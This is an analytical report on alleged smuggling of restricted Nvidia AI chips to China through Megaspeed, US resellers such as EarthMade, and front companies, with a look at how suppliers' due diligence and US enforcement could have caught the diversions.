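At least some of the chips were supposed to be in Malaysia. On 13 November 2026 the country's trade ministry said that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and that it was working with customs to find out whether chips the two companies had imported later left the country (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). Import records give investigators a starting total. It is better to compare that total with a physical count than with export records, because a smuggler is unlikely to declare the chips accurately on the way out.

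### Two years of investigation

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a short chronology of the case on 16 November, in a joint statement responding to press reports. Two House committees interviewed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, under oath on 2 December. He added the date Nvidia took on Megaspeed as a customer, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026), and the date of an early request for records, covered in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).

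| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Nvidia accepts Megaspeed as a customer |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation after its own monitoring turns up suspicious activity |
| Late 2024 | US authorities ask Nvidia for records related to Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
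| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers carry out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang |
| After the check | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |

The two departments did not give exact dates within June 2025, so it is unclear whether Nvidia stopped selling before or after the agents arrived. They also did not disclose what the agents saw or counted. Singaporean officers took part, which suggests that the check was in Singapore, but the sites that Nvidia had trouble visiting were in Malaysia. If the agents saw only an office, they could learn what Megaspeed claimed about its servers but could not verify it.

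The request in late 2024 gave Nvidia about half a year's warning before it stopped selling to Megaspeed. Teter told the committees that nobody had raised a concern about diversion. That may be literally true, because investigators often ask for records without explaining why, and sometimes the company they ask about is innocent. But US authorities have few reasons to ask a chip designer about one cloud company in Singapore, and export controls are the obvious one.

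A proportionate response from Nvidia in late 2024 would have been to ask Megaspeed for a list of its servers and their locations, then visit some of the sites. Nvidia could have held back new orders until it had the answers.

### What Nvidia asked in 2023

Teter said of Nvidia's 2023 review that "the diligence process did not find any red flags". The company under review had no revenue, but Teter told the committees that neither this nor its ownership structure had caused concern.

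Nvidia's position on revenue has some merit. A new cloud company has to buy GPUs before it can rent them out, and many were trying to do this in 2023. A chip designer that turned away every applicant without revenue would have sold only to established firms. But BIS's general list of red flags, which predates the AI boom, includes customers with little business background. Nvidia could reasonably have accepted Megaspeed after making inquiries, but it is hard to see how it found no reason to make them.

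The natural question was who would pay for the chips. The money could have come from investors, lenders or customers paying in advance, and Nvidia could have asked for the loan agreement or the customer contracts. Finding a Chinese customer would not have proved diversion, because Chinese companies could generally rent chips in Malaysia lawfully until the November 2026 rule on remote access. But Nvidia would have known who was providing the money, and could have watched for signs that the same customer wanted to take possession of the hardware.

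Ownership was more important, because sales to Megaspeed would have needed a licence if its parent company were Chinese. That rule dates from the autumn of 2023, so Nvidia may have accepted Megaspeed as a customer before it took effect, but the rule covered most of the later purchases. A seller therefore had to know who owned a customer to tell whether a sale was legal. In May 2025, when Megaspeed had been a customer for at least sixteen months, BIS explicitly made it a red flag for AI chip sales if the headquarters of a customer's parent company was unknown.

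Nvidia also needed to repeat the review as the account grew, because a check adequate for a start-up's first order is too weak for a customer that has spent billions. Banks review large accounts periodically for the same reason. Nvidia could have set spending thresholds, such as $50 million and $500 million, above which a customer must produce audited accounts, name its owners and open its sites to inspection.

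*DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, and that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law. The relationship is a conflict of interest in any decision about screening her company. The usual remedy is recusal, in which the executive tells the general counsel, takes no part in decisions about the customer, and receives no reports on it from the staff who make them. This works only if the executive discloses the conflict. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) states that Teter believes Jensen Huang withheld information from him.

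### What Nvidia could see after the sale

When lawmakers asked why Nvidia could not say where its chips were, Teter replied that the chips have no "inherent tracking mechanism". He compared them to Dell laptops and to the Toyota pickup trucks that ISIS drives.

The comparison is fair in that Nvidia, like Toyota, often sells through other companies and loses track of the product. But Toyota sells millions of vehicles a year to people who may drive them anywhere, while AI servers have far fewer buyers and are harder to move. An eight-GPU server weighs more than a hundred kilograms, needs a building with special power and cooling, and normally stays in its rack for years. An honest cloud operator can say which rack each server is in, because its technicians need to find the machine when it breaks.

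Nvidia's own records cover its sales to server makers, but not the server makers' sales to customers. To list every chip that Megaspeed bought, Nvidia would have to combine its records with those of each server maker and any reseller in between. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia about indirect as well as direct sales, so they evidently expected it to know about at least some of the indirect ones.

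Without such a list, a site visit can mislead even when everything on show is genuine. Suppose an operator has bought 136,000 GPUs and says they are at five sites. Nvidia's staff visit three and count 80,000 working GPUs, or 59 percent of the total. The other 56,000 could be running at the remaining two sites or could be in China, and the results of the three visits would be the same either way. A dishonest operator would open the sites that were full, so a refusal to open a site may be more informative than a successful visit to another.

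A full list of serial numbers makes checking the GPUs manageable. An auditor could draw 60 numbers at random and have the operator show each GPU responding in its rack. If 5 percent of the GPUs were missing (6,800 out of 136,000), there would be only about a 5 percent chance that all 60 were present. A larger customer would not require a larger sample, because the calculation depends on the share of GPUs that is missing. But the auditor must be able to enter every site, and the list must come from the server makers.

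### The decision to stop selling

Megaspeed denied Nvidia access to the Malaysian facilities for compliance checks, and Teter then directed staff to put the company on the no-sell list. A customer can have an innocent reason to refuse, such as a landlord who restricts visitors or tenants who don't want a supplier looking at their machines, but it could still offer an escorted visit or an independent auditor. Stopping sales until Megaspeed did so was the right response.

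BIS's request the month before may also have influenced the decision. At the interview, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked why Nvidia had cut off a company that was on no government list. The refused visits explain the cutoff, but not why Nvidia was pressing for access two years after it took on Megaspeed.

Teter said that Nvidia did not tell the US government about the block. BIS's guidance lets a doubtful seller drop the deal, so Nvidia may have done all it had to do about future sales. But BIS badly needed to know that a company already under investigation would not let its supplier see its Malaysian sites. BIS agents were preparing or had just finished their own check of the company, and telling them could have changed where they went and what they asked to see.

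Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that sales to Megaspeed had ended and that Alice Huang overstated her role there, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. This is consistent with Teter's testimony if the conversation took place well after June 2025. The remark about Huang is odder, because the joint statement gives her title as chief executive.

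Teter and Jensen Huang also gave conflicting testimony about when Huang learned of the decision. Teter said he told Huang "right away" and Huang accepted it. Huang, interviewed under oath the day before, said he hadn't known until "quite a bit later", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026). A dated message or calendar entry might settle it. If Teter is right, he told an executive with a conflict of interest, who did not obstruct the decision. If Huang is right, Nvidia's lawyer cut off a customer worth billions without the chief executive's knowledge. That would look strange in most companies, but it is close to what a recusal would have required here.

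The block did not stop Megaspeed from getting chips. Stanciuc reported Bloomberg's finding that the company imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips afterwards, equal to about a sixth of all its reported purchases.

These imports have several possible explanations. Megaspeed may have ordered some of the servers before the block. A server maker or reseller may have sold servers from its inventory to Megaspeed, with or without knowing that Nvidia had objected. Or another company may have placed the orders. Nvidia could address the first two by sending the no-sell list to every server maker and reseller and supplying GPUs only to those that follow it, but neither step would detect an order placed in another company's name.

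A later discovery makes old stock a weaker explanation for at least one machine. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that restricted Nvidia chips were running in a data center in China linked to Alice Huang. Bloomberg traced one GB300 rack there to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Server makers began shipping the GB300, a rack-sized machine with 72 GPUs, only in July 2025, so somebody delivered this rack after Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed. A link to Alice Huang is not necessarily a link to Megaspeed, and tracing the rack to Gigabyte does not show that Gigabyte knew where it would end up. But the rack's identity should lead to an invoice and then to the first buyer outside Gigabyte, which makes it a much better lead than a customs total.

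### The charges against Shao

The indictment unsealed on 8 December alleges the kind of purchase that a no-sell list cannot catch. Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen, faces three charges of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government. Scribner gives the combined maximum penalty as 30 years in prison. Prosecutors accuse Shao of financing the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and coordinating their shipment to China. They say he used companies he controlled to hide that he was ordering for Megaspeed and for customers in China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military.

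If this is accurate, Supermicro's order forms would have named one of Shao's companies, and Nvidia's records would have shown a sale to Supermicro. Neither company would have had a reason to look up Megaspeed. Screening by name cannot find a buyer that isn't named, so the seller has to trace the money or the servers. The allegation that Shao financed the purchases suggests that the money would have been easier to trace. A seller that asked where a little-known company got the money for a large order of AI servers might have learned that the servers were for somebody else.

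It is less obvious why Megaspeed would have needed a front. Nvidia had accepted it as a customer in 2023 and had apparently seen no problem with it for most of the next two years. Orders that Shao placed after June 2025 would make sense as a way around the block. Earlier orders would more likely have been meant to keep hardware bound for China out of Megaspeed's own records. Megaspeed could then have shown an auditor every server it had bought in its own name, still in its data centers. The dates of Shao's orders should therefore matter a good deal at trial.

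Several facts suggest that Megaspeed is not Company-1, the unnamed Southeast Asian buyer at the center of the March indictment. An FBI official quoted by the Department of Justice spoke of a "pass-through company", but prosecutors now describe Shao's companies as the front and Megaspeed as one of the parties behind it, which is the opposite role. BIS agents also checked Megaspeed in June 2025, six months before the check at Company-1's warehouse. The two could still be the same company, but the officer at the warehouse would then have been inspecting a buyer whose chief executive BIS agents had already interviewed, and would have had good reason to switch on a server. Company-1 could instead be one of Shao's companies, though that too is a guess.

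Estimates of smuggling may count some servers twice, because the Supermicro prosecution and Megaspeed are separate entries in Epoch AI's list. The list appeared eight months before prosecutors alleged that the Supermicro defendants were also supplying Megaspeed and its customers. If some servers are in both entries, the known total is too high, and so is any estimate that scales it up. The overlap may be small, since Megaspeed also acquired hardware in its own name, but any double counting should be corrected once the dates and quantities are public.

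The allegations will probably first be tested at Liaw's trial, because Shao and Chang are both fugitives. The jury will have to decide what Liaw knew, and may be able to do so without deciding what Megaspeed did. Six days before the new charges, Teter told the committees that he didn't know what the Supermicro case "has to do with Nvidia". Prosecutors now say that the defendants in that case were buying for one of Nvidia's customers.

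### The dispute over the Commerce Department's inquiry

Seventeen months passed between the check at Megaspeed and the first public US restriction on the company. Accounts differ on what the Commerce Department was doing in that time.

According to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026), the New York Times reported in November 2026 that Commerce had halted its inquiry after the lawyer's intervention. Days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) gave a more routine explanation, that Justice had asked for the pause. In a joint statement, the Departments of Commerce and Justice complained of "inaccurate information" in the press but did not specify which reports they meant. They said only that Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June 2025 check.

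Both accounts could be true. Prosecutors often ask an agency to pause its inquiry so that it doesn't reveal evidence or disturb witnesses, and Nvidia's lawyer could have contacted officials in the same weeks. The Times account is damaging only if the contact caused the pause. To find out, Congress would need the dates of Justice's request and the lawyer's approach, and any instructions that Commerce officials gave their investigators about dealing with Nvidia. The joint statement includes none of these, and it is hardly neutral, since it credits the result to the "excellent work" of Commerce under its secretary, Howard Lutnick.

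According to the committee chairmen, Nvidia approached the government because Alice Huang had asked for information about Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted this as a favour to her. Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility", which is far from confirming it. But whatever the motive, a supplier that helps a customer find out about an investigation is no longer acting as a check on that customer.

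The pause also doesn't explain why BIS left Megaspeed off its Entity List, which names companies that sellers may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the department's handling of restrictions on the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but by the end of June 2025 agents had visited Megaspeed and questioned its chief executive, so there was little secrecy left to protect. Investigators may have wanted to see who would supply the company next. If so, waiting had a serious drawback, since the $787 million of imports that Bloomberg found came in after Nvidia's block.

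BIS finally filed a rule on 23 November 2026 adding seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to the list, according to Faisal's *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (2026). They include Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and a second Malaysian company, MSFusion. Malaysia then advised its data-center operators not to host the seven, lease them space or provide them with services, CNA reported in *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). DayOne, a large data-center company, cut its ties with Speedmatrix because of the US listing, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

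If data-center operators cut ties with Megaspeed, its servers will have to be moved, and someone watching a truck leave the site could not tell whether it was headed to another data hall or to a port. Malaysian officials could ask each operator to list the serial numbers before any servers leave. The operators may also have older evidence, since companies that host servers usually meter their electricity and log deliveries. Their bills could show whether Megaspeed's halls ever drew as much power as the servers it bought would need.

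### Congress and Nvidia's new rule

The House committees released the 183-page transcript of Teter's interview on 7 December. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), Moolenaar and Brian Mast, chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said there were "real questions" about whether Nvidia had maintained basic compliance systems. They also questioned whether Jensen Huang had the company take improper actions for Megaspeed. Both men want stronger export controls and chose to publish excerpts that support their position, but the testimony about the 2023 review is damaging even without their commentary.

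Nvidia's defence is that it found nothing wrong in 2023, stopped selling when Megaspeed refused a check, and still has no knowledge of any diversion. Asked whether he knew of Megaspeed sending chips to China, Teter said, "I don't think I know that even today." This defence is legally sound as far as it goes, since nobody has charged Nvidia and actual knowledge is hard to prove. But the export rules define knowledge more broadly, so they can also cover a company that avoids finding out. Nvidia is exposed from the first records request in late 2024 until June 2025, because it had a reason to ask questions during that time and had not yet stopped selling. Its questions to Megaspeed in those months, and the answers it got, would show how seriously it took the warning. Lutnick is due to face questions about the government's side of the case before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

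Nvidia announced a new policy on 30 November, two days before Teter compared its chips to pickup trucks. Cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its data-center GPUs would have to prove where the hardware is, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Providers in Southeast Asia must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. If such a rule had applied in 2023, Nvidia could have asked about the servers in a Malaysian building without first getting permission to enter it. The rule would have had less effect on orders like those that prosecutors attribute to Shao, because a company that exists to hide the real buyer doesn't need to become an official partner.

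## American resellers and false end users: EarthMade and three other prosecutions

A company that hides a Chinese buyer can be in the United States as well as in Southeast Asia. Federal prosecutors have charged people who allegedly bought controlled chips through companies in California, Florida and Texas. They have also charged three men who tried to buy from a California hardware company in the names of Thai firms. A server maker needs no export licence to sell to an American reseller, because the sale is domestic, and it relies on the reseller to state honestly who will use the servers. At least one of the eleven defendants has pleaded guilty, but most of the allegations against the others are untested.

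### EarthMade Computer

EarthMade Computer, in City of Industry near Los Angeles, is a solution provider, a reseller that also helps customers choose and configure equipment. Its website offered many Supermicro-based servers, one Dell model and some Nvidia products, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). Federal agents arrested the owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026, and the Justice Department announced the charges in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

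Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others ordered servers through EarthMade and gave the manufacturers false papers naming end users and destinations that needed no licence. Lui and the others allegedly shipped the servers to countries including Malaysia and Singapore, and from there to China. Prosecutors have not named the manufacturers.

They describe an order that Lui placed with a US manufacturer in January 2024 for 27 servers, at a price of about $7.6 million, according to MyNewsLA's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026). He and another person allegedly arranged to ship the servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, with a packing list showing that they contained controlled GPUs. In March somebody else in the scheme told a Malaysian government official by email that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

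Taken alone, the order was unremarkable. The price comes to about $281,000 per server, which is plausible for a machine with eight H100s. Twenty-seven such machines would need about 270 kilowatts before cooling, which many ordinary data centers could supply.

At the same price, the whole $300 million account would buy about 1,070 servers, which would need nearly 11 megawatts of power. A manufacturer that added up EarthMade's orders could have asked which data centers had room for all those servers. But Lui allegedly deceived more than one manufacturer, so each may have seen only part of the total.

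| Fact | Who could know it, and when |
|---|---|
| The servers contained controlled GPUs | The manufacturer, before the sale |
| The size and growth of EarthMade's orders | The manufacturer, for its own sales |
| The end user and destination on the papers | The manufacturer, before the sale |
| Whether that end user had a suitable site | The manufacturer, if it asked somebody independent |
| The 27 servers left Los Angeles for Kuala Lumpur | The freight forwarder and customs, at export |
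| Two Malaysian companies paid EarthMade $176 million | EarthMade and its bank, during 2024 |
| The 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China | A Malaysian official, by March 2024 |

At the time, the manufacturers had only BIS's general list of red flags to go by, since the ones for AI chips came later.

The payments were probably the best clue. EarthMade received more than $176 million from the two Malaysian companies between January and October 2024. Kovar calls them shipping companies, while MyNewsLA reports only that they were involved in the shipments. If they were freight firms, the payments were very odd. A data-center operator normally pays for its own servers or has a lender pay, and a freight firm has little reason to spend tens of millions of dollars on the cargo it carries unless it is acting for somebody else.

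The manufacturer would have seen only EarthMade's own payment. It could have asked for the end user's order and, with the customer's consent, for the end user's bank to confirm the payment to EarthMade. Lui could have forged the order fairly easily, but the bank's confirmation would have been harder to fake if the manufacturer had contacted the bank itself.

Repeat orders would also have given the manufacturer some leverage, because it could have refused to ship a second batch until it had seen the first one running. If the email is accurate, a visitor in March 2024 would have found none of the 27 servers at the site named on the paperwork. If the payments came in evenly, about $123 million of the $176 million would have arrived after that month.

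Prosecutors have not explained why anyone told a Malaysian official about the transfer, or whether the official passed the information to the United States. Malaysia was not responsible for enforcing the US licence requirement, so the official may not have seen a reason to pass it on. If BIS had learned of the email at the time, it could have warned the manufacturers before most of the money arrived.

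In the Justice Department announcement, FBI official Roman Rozhavsky said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. Prosecutors say only that the buyer of the 27 servers was based in China. They do not need to prove that the buyer was the government to convict Lui, because an unlicensed export to a private company would also be illegal.

### A real-estate company as the buyer

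In the Tampa case, the front company was an unlikely buyer of AI chips. Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in a property deal, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Ho, Li and Jing Chen allegedly looked for customers in China and then placed orders through Janford and another US company.

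Prosecutors say the group exported 400 Nvidia A100 GPUs to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s. The defendants allegedly received $3.89 million from China by wire transfer.

A seller could have noticed without a site visit that Janford, a real-estate company, was buying data-center GPUs. But one of the sellers was Brian Raymond, who had an electronics company in Alabama. Prosecutors say he supplied the GPUs for illegal export. If that is true, Janford did not have to fool him with its cover story. It did not have to fool Raymond's suppliers either, because they were selling to an electronics company with an obvious reason to buy GPUs.

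Nvidia or a server maker could reduce this problem by requiring dealers to report the next buyer for each serial number. Raymond would then have had to report a sale to a real-estate company or invent another customer, and a compliance officer with no financial stake in the sale could have checked the name. The other vendors in the case may have been honest, and they would have benefited from a quick check of Janford's business.

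Ho seems to have realised that the name was a weakness. In May 2025 he tried to change it to "Janford AI Solutions Realty", according to FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. A seller who checked only the new name might have been reassured, so it is worth looking up a customer's previous names and when they changed.

### New labels in a New Jersey warehouse

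The buyer in the Houston case, which investigators called Operation Gatekeeper, also had few resources. A US attorney quoted in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) said that Hao Global, a Texas company operated by Alan Hao Hsu, had "virtually no assets or resources". Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Wire China puts the value of the chips that the ring exported or tried to export at $160 million or more, and Covering Katy reports that about $50 million worth reached China.

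BIS agent Christopher O'Neill (2025) says in *Criminal Complaint* that a Houston company, evidently Hao Global, bought at least $60 million worth of GPUs from a global technology company in the United States. In March 2025 the Houston company scheduled a pickup at the seller's distribution center, and the GPUs went to a warehouse in New York at the request of a Chinese logistics company. The seller could see that a truck had come for the order, but it would have had to ask about the delivery address to learn that it was a warehouse.

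The logistics company arranged for "engineers" to test the goods before they left. According to O'Neill, Fanyue Gong hired these men to cover Nvidia's labels with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that does not seem to exist. The new labels made real GPUs look like harmless parts, so export declarations could describe them as "adapters" that needed no licence. In the Supermicro-linked case, by contrast, labels allegedly made replicas look like servers.

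Several people outside the scheme could have noticed a problem:

- The US warehouse company received orders with only the number, weight and size of the pallets, without the usual description of their contents. Its representative had seen that the goods were marked "Nvidia".
- The New York shipping company filed declarations for a Colorado exporter but took instructions from somebody in Hong Kong. Agents who visited the exporter's address found a co-working space where nobody had heard of it.
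- US Customs received declarations with the export classification left blank and an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport as the final destination.

The shipping company could have phoned the Colorado exporter at a number it had found independently. Customs could have held shipments declared as electronics with no classification and opened a few boxes. An officer would soon have seen that the labels were false, because an eight-GPU baseboard looks quite different from an adapter.

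The warehouse representative gave investigators photographs and delivery orders. Two days after interviewing the representative, agents sent an undercover officer to a warehouse in New Jersey, where one of the workers said they were changing the labels for "export purposes". The agents seized more than $30 million worth of GPUs and other equipment. The warehouse company had already handled several shipments before the interview, so this check came late, but it worked because somebody with access to the goods spoke to investigators.

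According to *Criminal Complaint*, by another BIS agent, Fox (2025), the smugglers thought the undercover officer had stolen the GPUs, and one of them offered $1 million to get them back. He insisted on an inspection before paying, rather than relying on labels.

Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly helped arrange the inspectors. Fox accuses him of joining the scheme in late May 2025, after the seizure, and of helping prepare a false story to persuade BIS to release the goods. He also allegedly let the smugglers store another batch of GPUs at his company's premises. An employee there told investigators that Yuan had warned against attaching the false labels because they would look suspicious.

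The evidence against Gong includes group messages about covering Nvidia's trademark and statements from a worker who had changed labels for him. The worker said that Gong never explained the purpose. The defence will probably question the worker's motives, because he was under arrest for an immigration offence when he first spoke to agents. The messages are stronger evidence because they show that Gong sent people to cover the labels, but prosecutors still have to convince a jury that he knew the goods were leaving the country illegally.

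### A seller that questioned its customer

Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to buy servers from a California hardware company but received none. In October 2023 English, claiming to act for a Thai company, ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, for about $170 million, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. He signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he sent more than $20 million as partial payment.

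Later that month, while discussing a compliance review with the seller by email, English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the conversation. The seller pointed out that Zheng's company was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the email. It also reminded English that US companies could not sell to businesses headquartered in China. In early February the chip maker tried to verify the end user in Thailand and failed. The sale did not go through.

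CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* links the servers to Supermicro. An Nvidia spokesperson told CRN that "our due diligence process works well". The process did work well for this order, but the buyers had made due diligence easier by asking the seller to copy in a man with a Chinese company. Nvidia accepted Megaspeed as a customer in the same year that English placed the order.

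It is unclear whether the seller would have stopped the order without the chip maker. The seller's staff had noticed the warning signs, but the company had taken a $20 million deposit before finishing its compliance review. Finishing the review first would have been better, because a large deposit makes it harder to refuse a customer.

In April 2024, English ordered 500 servers from the same seller in the name of another Thai company and signed another end-user certificate. That order failed too. The Justice Department does not say why, or whether the seller had reported the first attempt to BIS. Screening the new company's name would not have connected the two orders, so a seller should also keep a list of the people behind orders it has refused.

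The men were much less careful in their private messages than in their paperwork. When Kelly mentioned that the seller wanted company details, English replied, "I fake these weeks ago." In March 2024 Kelly drafted a message to find companies that could act as a "pass through partner for customers in China", and Zheng told him to remove every mention of China. If the messages are authentic, they are much stronger evidence of conspiracy than anything reporters have quoted from Liaw.

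Kelly's draft also shows that one seller's refusal may not stop a buyer. His first order had stalled, and he was looking for other companies to buy through. A seller's report of the attempt to BIS might have helped the next seller recognise the same people.

### Charges, pleas and a dispute over evidence

Most of the defendants face a conspiracy charge, the most serious of the four degrees of involvement described earlier, but their alleged roles differed considerably.

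| Defendant | Alleged or admitted role | Charges | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Lui | Bought through EarthMade with false papers | Export conspiracy, smuggling, money-laundering conspiracy | Arrest in October 2026 |
| Hon Ning Ho | Co-owned Janford and arranged purchases | Export conspiracy and four violations, three smuggling counts, money laundering | In jail, November 2025 |
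| Brian Raymond | Supplied GPUs for export | Export conspiracy and two violations, smuggling, money laundering | Arrest in November 2025 |
| Cham Li | Co-owned Janford and sought Chinese customers | Export conspiracy and one violation, smuggling, money-laundering conspiracy | Arrest in November 2025 |
| Jing Chen | Sought Chinese customers | Same as Li | In jail, November 2025 |
| Alan Hao Hsu | Admitted smuggling through Hao Global | Smuggling-related charges | Guilty plea in October 2025 |
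| Fanyue Gong | Hired workers to change labels | Conspiracy, smuggling | Not-guilty plea; trial delayed in June 2026 |
| Benlin Yuan | Arranged inspectors and a false story for BIS | Export conspiracy | Not-guilty plea; trial delayed in June 2026 |
| Stanley Zheng | Linked the group to buyers in China | Conspiracy to smuggle and violate export controls | Arrest in March 2026 |
| Matthew Kelly | Looked for partners and customers | Same as Zheng | Surrender in March 2026 |
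| Tommy Shad English | Placed orders and signed false certificates | Same as Zheng | Surrender in March 2026 |

Prosecutors brought the case against Zheng, Kelly and English by criminal complaint, which is an earlier step than an indictment. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants, which matches the eleven here plus the three originally charged in the Supermicro-linked case. It mentions guilty pleas, judgments and one decision excluding key evidence. It does not name the case or explain that decision, so it is unclear how much the exclusion matters.

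In a separate disclosure dispute in Houston, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors in early June 2026 to give the defence unpublished White House material about President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell some chips to China. He had indicated that he would otherwise have grounds to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Prosecutors argued that the communications were privileged.

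Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported that Hoyt withdrew the order on 15 June and delayed the trial. The defence might have used the material to argue that chips the government was willing to sell to China were not very dangerous. Even if a jury agreed, a later change of policy would not retroactively license an earlier shipment.

### Why a reseller might not ask

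A common explanation for sales like these is that resellers have little reason to question buyers closely. A reseller keeps a small part of each server's price, so it has to sell many servers. If it refuses an order, it loses the profit immediately, and a competitor may make the sale anyway. If it fills the order, it gets paid even if the servers end up in China, and the harm falls on others. An employee on commission has even less reason to refuse, because the firm would pay most of any fine.

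The possible penalties are large, though. Suppose a seller keeps 5 percent of the $7.6 million that EarthMade paid for its 27 servers, or $380,000. A civil penalty can reach twice the value of a transaction, or $15.2 million here, so a 2.5 percent chance of paying that much would cancel out the expected profit. Sending someone to Malaysia for a week might cost only $10,000. The seller worries more about having to give up the sale if the visitor finds an empty building.

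The threat works only if sellers think BIS might penalise them. Prosecutors have charged none of the manufacturers that sold to EarthMade, and say those companies received false papers. EarthMade also apparently arranged the export itself, so a case against a manufacturer would probably depend on what the manufacturer knew. An American reseller therefore reduces the seller's risk as well as hiding the buyer.

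Enforcement inside the Commerce Department may also have been weak. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quotes a source saying that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce", and reports that investigators turned to the FBI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick denied the allegations, according to International Business Times' *Commerce Investigators Sent Nvidia Cases to FBI After Being Thwarted Within Department* (2026). If the insiders are right, careless sellers faced less risk of punishment than one would expect from the law.

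Resellers can reasonably reply that a small firm cannot verify a buyer on the other side of the world. A firm with ten employees may have no lawyer in Bangkok and nobody who can read a Thai company register, and it would struggle to detect a forged lease or an accomplice at the data center.

This reply does not fit most of the orders in these cases. Janford and Hao Global were American companies, so a seller could have checked their business and finances without going abroad. The global company that sold Hao Global $60 million worth of GPUs had far more resources than a small dealer, and could have asked how a company with almost no assets was paying. Lui and Raymond ran smaller businesses, but prosecutors say that they took part in the schemes, so being unable to verify the buyer would be no defence for them.

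The reply applies better to the Thai orders, because the end user was abroad and the chip maker could not confirm who it was. But the seller did not need proof that the Thai company was a front, because failing to verify a customer is reason enough to stop. The order is also evidence that sellers do not always put profit first. At a 5 percent margin, the California company gave up about $8.5 million in profit, although it might have acted differently if the chip maker had approved the customer.

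A well-prepared foreign buyer can still fool a small, honest reseller. The server maker could prevent much of this by checking the end user itself and delivering straight to the data center, since it has more staff and may already have engineers in the country. Resellers have a commercial reason to resist, because a server maker that knows the customer's name can offer to sell directly next time. The server maker could promise to keep the names within its compliance department, and resellers would have more reason to believe it if the contract made the company pay them for any customer it took.

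## Prosecutions in Singapore and Taiwan for deceiving suppliers and exporting servers

Prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan have also charged people over diverted servers, but not with breaking US export rules. The main charge in Singapore is defrauding the companies that supplied the servers. In Taiwan, the main charges are breach of trust and forgery, and the defendants include an Nvidia manager. Neither case has reached a verdict.

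### The Singapore fraud case

The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip. On 26 February 2025 officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men the next day. Alan Wei Zhaolun was the chief executive of Aperia International, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie was its head of sales. Police say the third man, Li Ming, a Chinese national, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors later charged Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

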